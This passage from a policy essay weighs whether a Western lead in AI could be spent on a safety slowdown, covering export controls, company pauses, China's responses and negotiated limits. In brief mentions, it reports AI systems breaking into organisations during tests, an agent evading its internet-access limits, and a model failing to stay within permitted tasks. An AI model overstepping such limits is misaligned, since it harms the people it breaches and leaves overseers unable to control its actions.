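ChinaTalk is more hopeful about milder measures. If American companies held back new models for six more months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from them, so the true gap might stay the same or grow. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, but by less than one might expect, because each improvement needs several times as much computing power as the one before. If each step in ability took ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gave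 up half its chips would fall behind by only log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a step.

Release delays slow public access to models but not their development, so a company could still build a dangerous model that escapes or is stolen. ChinaTalk accepts that such a delay does not amount to pacing. A delay would help most against misuse by customers and least against loss of control during development.

A government could try to lengthen the lead instead of using it up. Amodei supports limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would close some of the routes that ChinaTalk lists, but they would not stop researchers from reading papers or hearing that a method had worked, which was enough for DeepSeek to catch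 up with OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months.

A country can also lead in AI models without leading in power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and engineers would no longer matter. China is strong in several of these. Unless AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh them all, a country could be ahead in models for years without dominating anyone.

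### Whether the leader would spend it on safety

The plan fails if the leader uses its time to get further ahead. Anthropic is a useful test because its chief executive is the best-known supporter of the buffer. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back a model. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

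This is the buffer argument applied to a single company, but a country's lead does not free its companies from competing with each other. Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI, not a Chinese company. If the two are level, neither has a significant lead, so under such a rule neither would pause, even if both were a year ahead of China.

Yet both companies did hold back some work in the months that followed:

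- **OpenAI, August.** After the attack on Hugging Face it paused part of its training, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*, published in September.
- **Anthropic, August.** In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* it said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.
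- **OpenAI, September.** An agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models that involved tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.
- **OpenAI, late September.** It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests. Reuters took this from a report in the Wall Street Journal.

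These decisions required sacrifices, so they are better evidence than promises. They also suggest that companies can stop for a while without a comfortable lead, since OpenAI and Anthropic were competing closely throughout. That is encouraging for safety, but it counts against the buffer argument, which holds that restraint depends on having a lead.

However, the companies paused in response to accidents and alarming tests, and none did so simply because it was far enough ahead. The pauses were also partial and mostly short. Two weeks is about 7 percent of a lead of six and a half months. After a public hacking scandal, a company may also pause to reassure customers, investors and regulators, and that pressure could fade after a few months without another incident.

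Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but this is his own account. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept the companies in the same order would benefit the leader. Amodei may well be sincere, since his proposals would bind Anthropic too, but other companies have reason to suspect him.

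Amodei accepts that voluntary restraint is not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compares advanced models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block a model's release if independent tests find unacceptable risks. His November proposals would go further by setting speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. Rules like these could solve the problem of evenly matched competitors, because every company in the country would have to slow down together.

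Washington mostly decides whether to use a national lead to slow AI development. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and neither that month's voluntary accord nor his later talk of "joint guardrails" has produced a binding rule. A bloc can lead without slowing down, and in 2026 its most powerful government preferred to move as fast as possible.

### How China might answer

China could cancel the gain by making its own chips, doing more with the chips it has, or trying to stop the leader. It has made more progress toward self-reliance in demand than in supply. Its companies now want Huawei's chips, but Huawei makes far too few.

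Amodei's case for export controls depends on timing. He thinks China is several years behind in making advanced chips in large numbers, and he expects powerful AI to arrive in that time. If he is right, Chinese substitutes will come too late to matter. If powerful AI takes fifteen years to arrive, the controls will have helped create a separate Chinese chip industry, and the West will have lost its leverage by the time it most needs it. Supporters and opponents of controls often argue about China's factories when they really disagree about how soon AI will become decisive.

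Scarcity has also pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Transformer, says they are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Greater efficiency only partly makes up for the shortage. A method that halves the cost of training also helps an American company once it learns of the method, and the American company has many more chips to use it on. Efficiency would cancel the lead only if China kept its methods secret, or if adding more chips stopped bringing much improvement.

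China might also find a different route to AGI, though this is less likely. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, both argue that true AGI needs a body that can act in the world. If they are right, China's strength in manufacturing might matter much more than a lead in language models.

China's political response has been hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The charge has some basis, since Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States withholds chips from it. China might still cooperate to prevent accidents that both countries fear, but it will probably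 treat a slowdown that preserves an American lead as another restriction on Chinese AI.

China's most important response would come near the end of the race. Aschenbrenner expects China to accept a deal once it sees that it can't win. But the bloc would face a commitment problem, because it could break its promise once it was dominant. Suppose China values the deal at 0.5 if the bloc keeps it and 0 if the bloc breaks it, and values an attempt at sabotage at 0.2. China would accept only if it thought the bloc was at least 40 percent likely to keep its word. Washington has spent years imposing, lifting and reimposing controls, so Chinese leaders might think the likelihood is lower than that.

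The bloc could improve the deal's chances of working by making the promise early, while China could still punish it for cheating. It could also share some benefits in advance or put part of its computing power under joint control. Each of these steps would reduce its lead, so the bloc would have to stop short of the dominance that was supposed to produce the deal.

### Whether anyone could trust the leader

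Amodei sees democracies as a risk too. When he ranks those who might use AI to seize power, he puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of undemocratic countries with large data centres and ahead of AI companies. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. He would ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and notes that existing safeguards in some democracies are already eroding.

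Amodei's reason is that AI needs so few people to operate it. A general who wanted to overthrow an elected government today would need thousands of soldiers to obey, whereas a handful of people could direct an army of drones. The danger exists in the United States as well as China, even if American courts and elections make abuse less likely. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over domestic surveillance suggests that Amodei's own government would oppose the limits he wants.

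The existing bloc, Pax Silica, also differs from the one Amodei describes. It includes two monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The UAE is building very large data centres, which puts it in his category of undemocratic states that could seize the machines on their territory. Brazil, one of the world's largest democracies, joined China's organisation instead. Washington has chosen its partners for their chips, minerals, energy and money, so arguments about the virtues of democratic government only partly support this coalition.

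States outside the bloc have further reasons to worry. They would have no say in the risks the leader took, and they would get the benefits of the entente by adopting political terms set by the leading states. Some would gladly accept those terms in exchange for cheap medicine and better technology. Others have lived under foreign empires that also promised progress, and might prefer two competing suppliers to a single benevolent one.

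A balance between suppliers gives smaller states a choice, but it does not protect people inside an autocracy. Someone who gives great weight to the citizens of China or Russia may therefore disagree with someone who mainly worries about the independence of Malaysia or Kenya. Neither interest is obviously more important, and calling the outcome "safer" hides the choice between them.

### The case for not seeking dominance

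The strongest objection is that it may not matter who wins. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that the entente strategy is fundamentally flawed and harms American security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Amadori and colleagues note that people who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate the world usually assume that it could control the system. People who expect human extinction agree about how powerful the system would be, but think nobody could control it. If the second group is right, the outcome would be extinction whether the allied bloc or China won.

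*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, does not rely on such a pessimistic assumption. It weighs the dangers of war and loss of control against an advantage that espionage could make short-lived, as Rendall and colleagues note when citing it. The alternative to racing would combine cooperation with deterrence. Each side would stay strong enough to protect itself, invest in safety, and avoid scaring the other into a race that neither has fully joined. The best evidence for this approach is that Beijing does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, so an American push for dominance could prompt it to start.

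A negotiated slowdown could provide the year or two that a lead probably can't, because neither side would lose ground to the other by slowing down. Amodei doubted in January that anyone could persuade autocracies to stop, because the technology is so valuable and there is no way to enforce a promise. Barnett, who favours restraint, agrees that a state slowing alone risks falling behind, and that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification.

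That reply is correct but does not show how reliable verification has to be. Suppose that pressing for a lead carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a slowdown that both sides honor carries 5 percent, and a slowdown that the rival secretly violates carries 25 percent. If q is the chance of a secret violation, the average risk of the slowdown is 5 + 20q percent, which is lower than 15 whenever q is below one half. Inspectors who caught most cheating would be enough. But if a secret violation carried a 60 percent risk, because it would let a dictatorship dominate the world, q would have to be below about 18 percent. An agreement therefore needs stricter verification the more one fears an authoritarian victory.

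Aschenbrenner would have the bloc win first and negotiate afterwards, but Barnett argues that some limits become almost impossible to restore. Once a developer has trained a model that can do AI research on its own, limits on human researchers achieve much less, and no inspector could confirm that every copy of the model had been deleted. A bloc that waited until it was dominant would have to enforce its terms by force or constant surveillance, while an agreement negotiated earlier could still rely on counting chips and watching factories.

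An unwilling rival remains the hardest problem for this view. Both China and the United States have declined some opportunities to be open. The White House rejected a slowdown in 2026 before anyone had tested whether Beijing would join one, so Chinese unwillingness is plausible but unproven. Supporters of a lead can reasonably argue against risking everything to find out whether China would cooperate.

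ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without an agreement and still keep some of its lead, because slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to copy. Rendall and colleagues also want Washington to work on safety both alone and with others. Required testing, independent evaluators and tighter security would delay American companies by weeks or a few months, and the measured lead could be long enough to absorb that delay. If Beijing responded with limits of its own, both countries could adopt stricter ones. If it did not, the United States would still have time to change course, provided it kept measuring the gap and had not already used up its lead.
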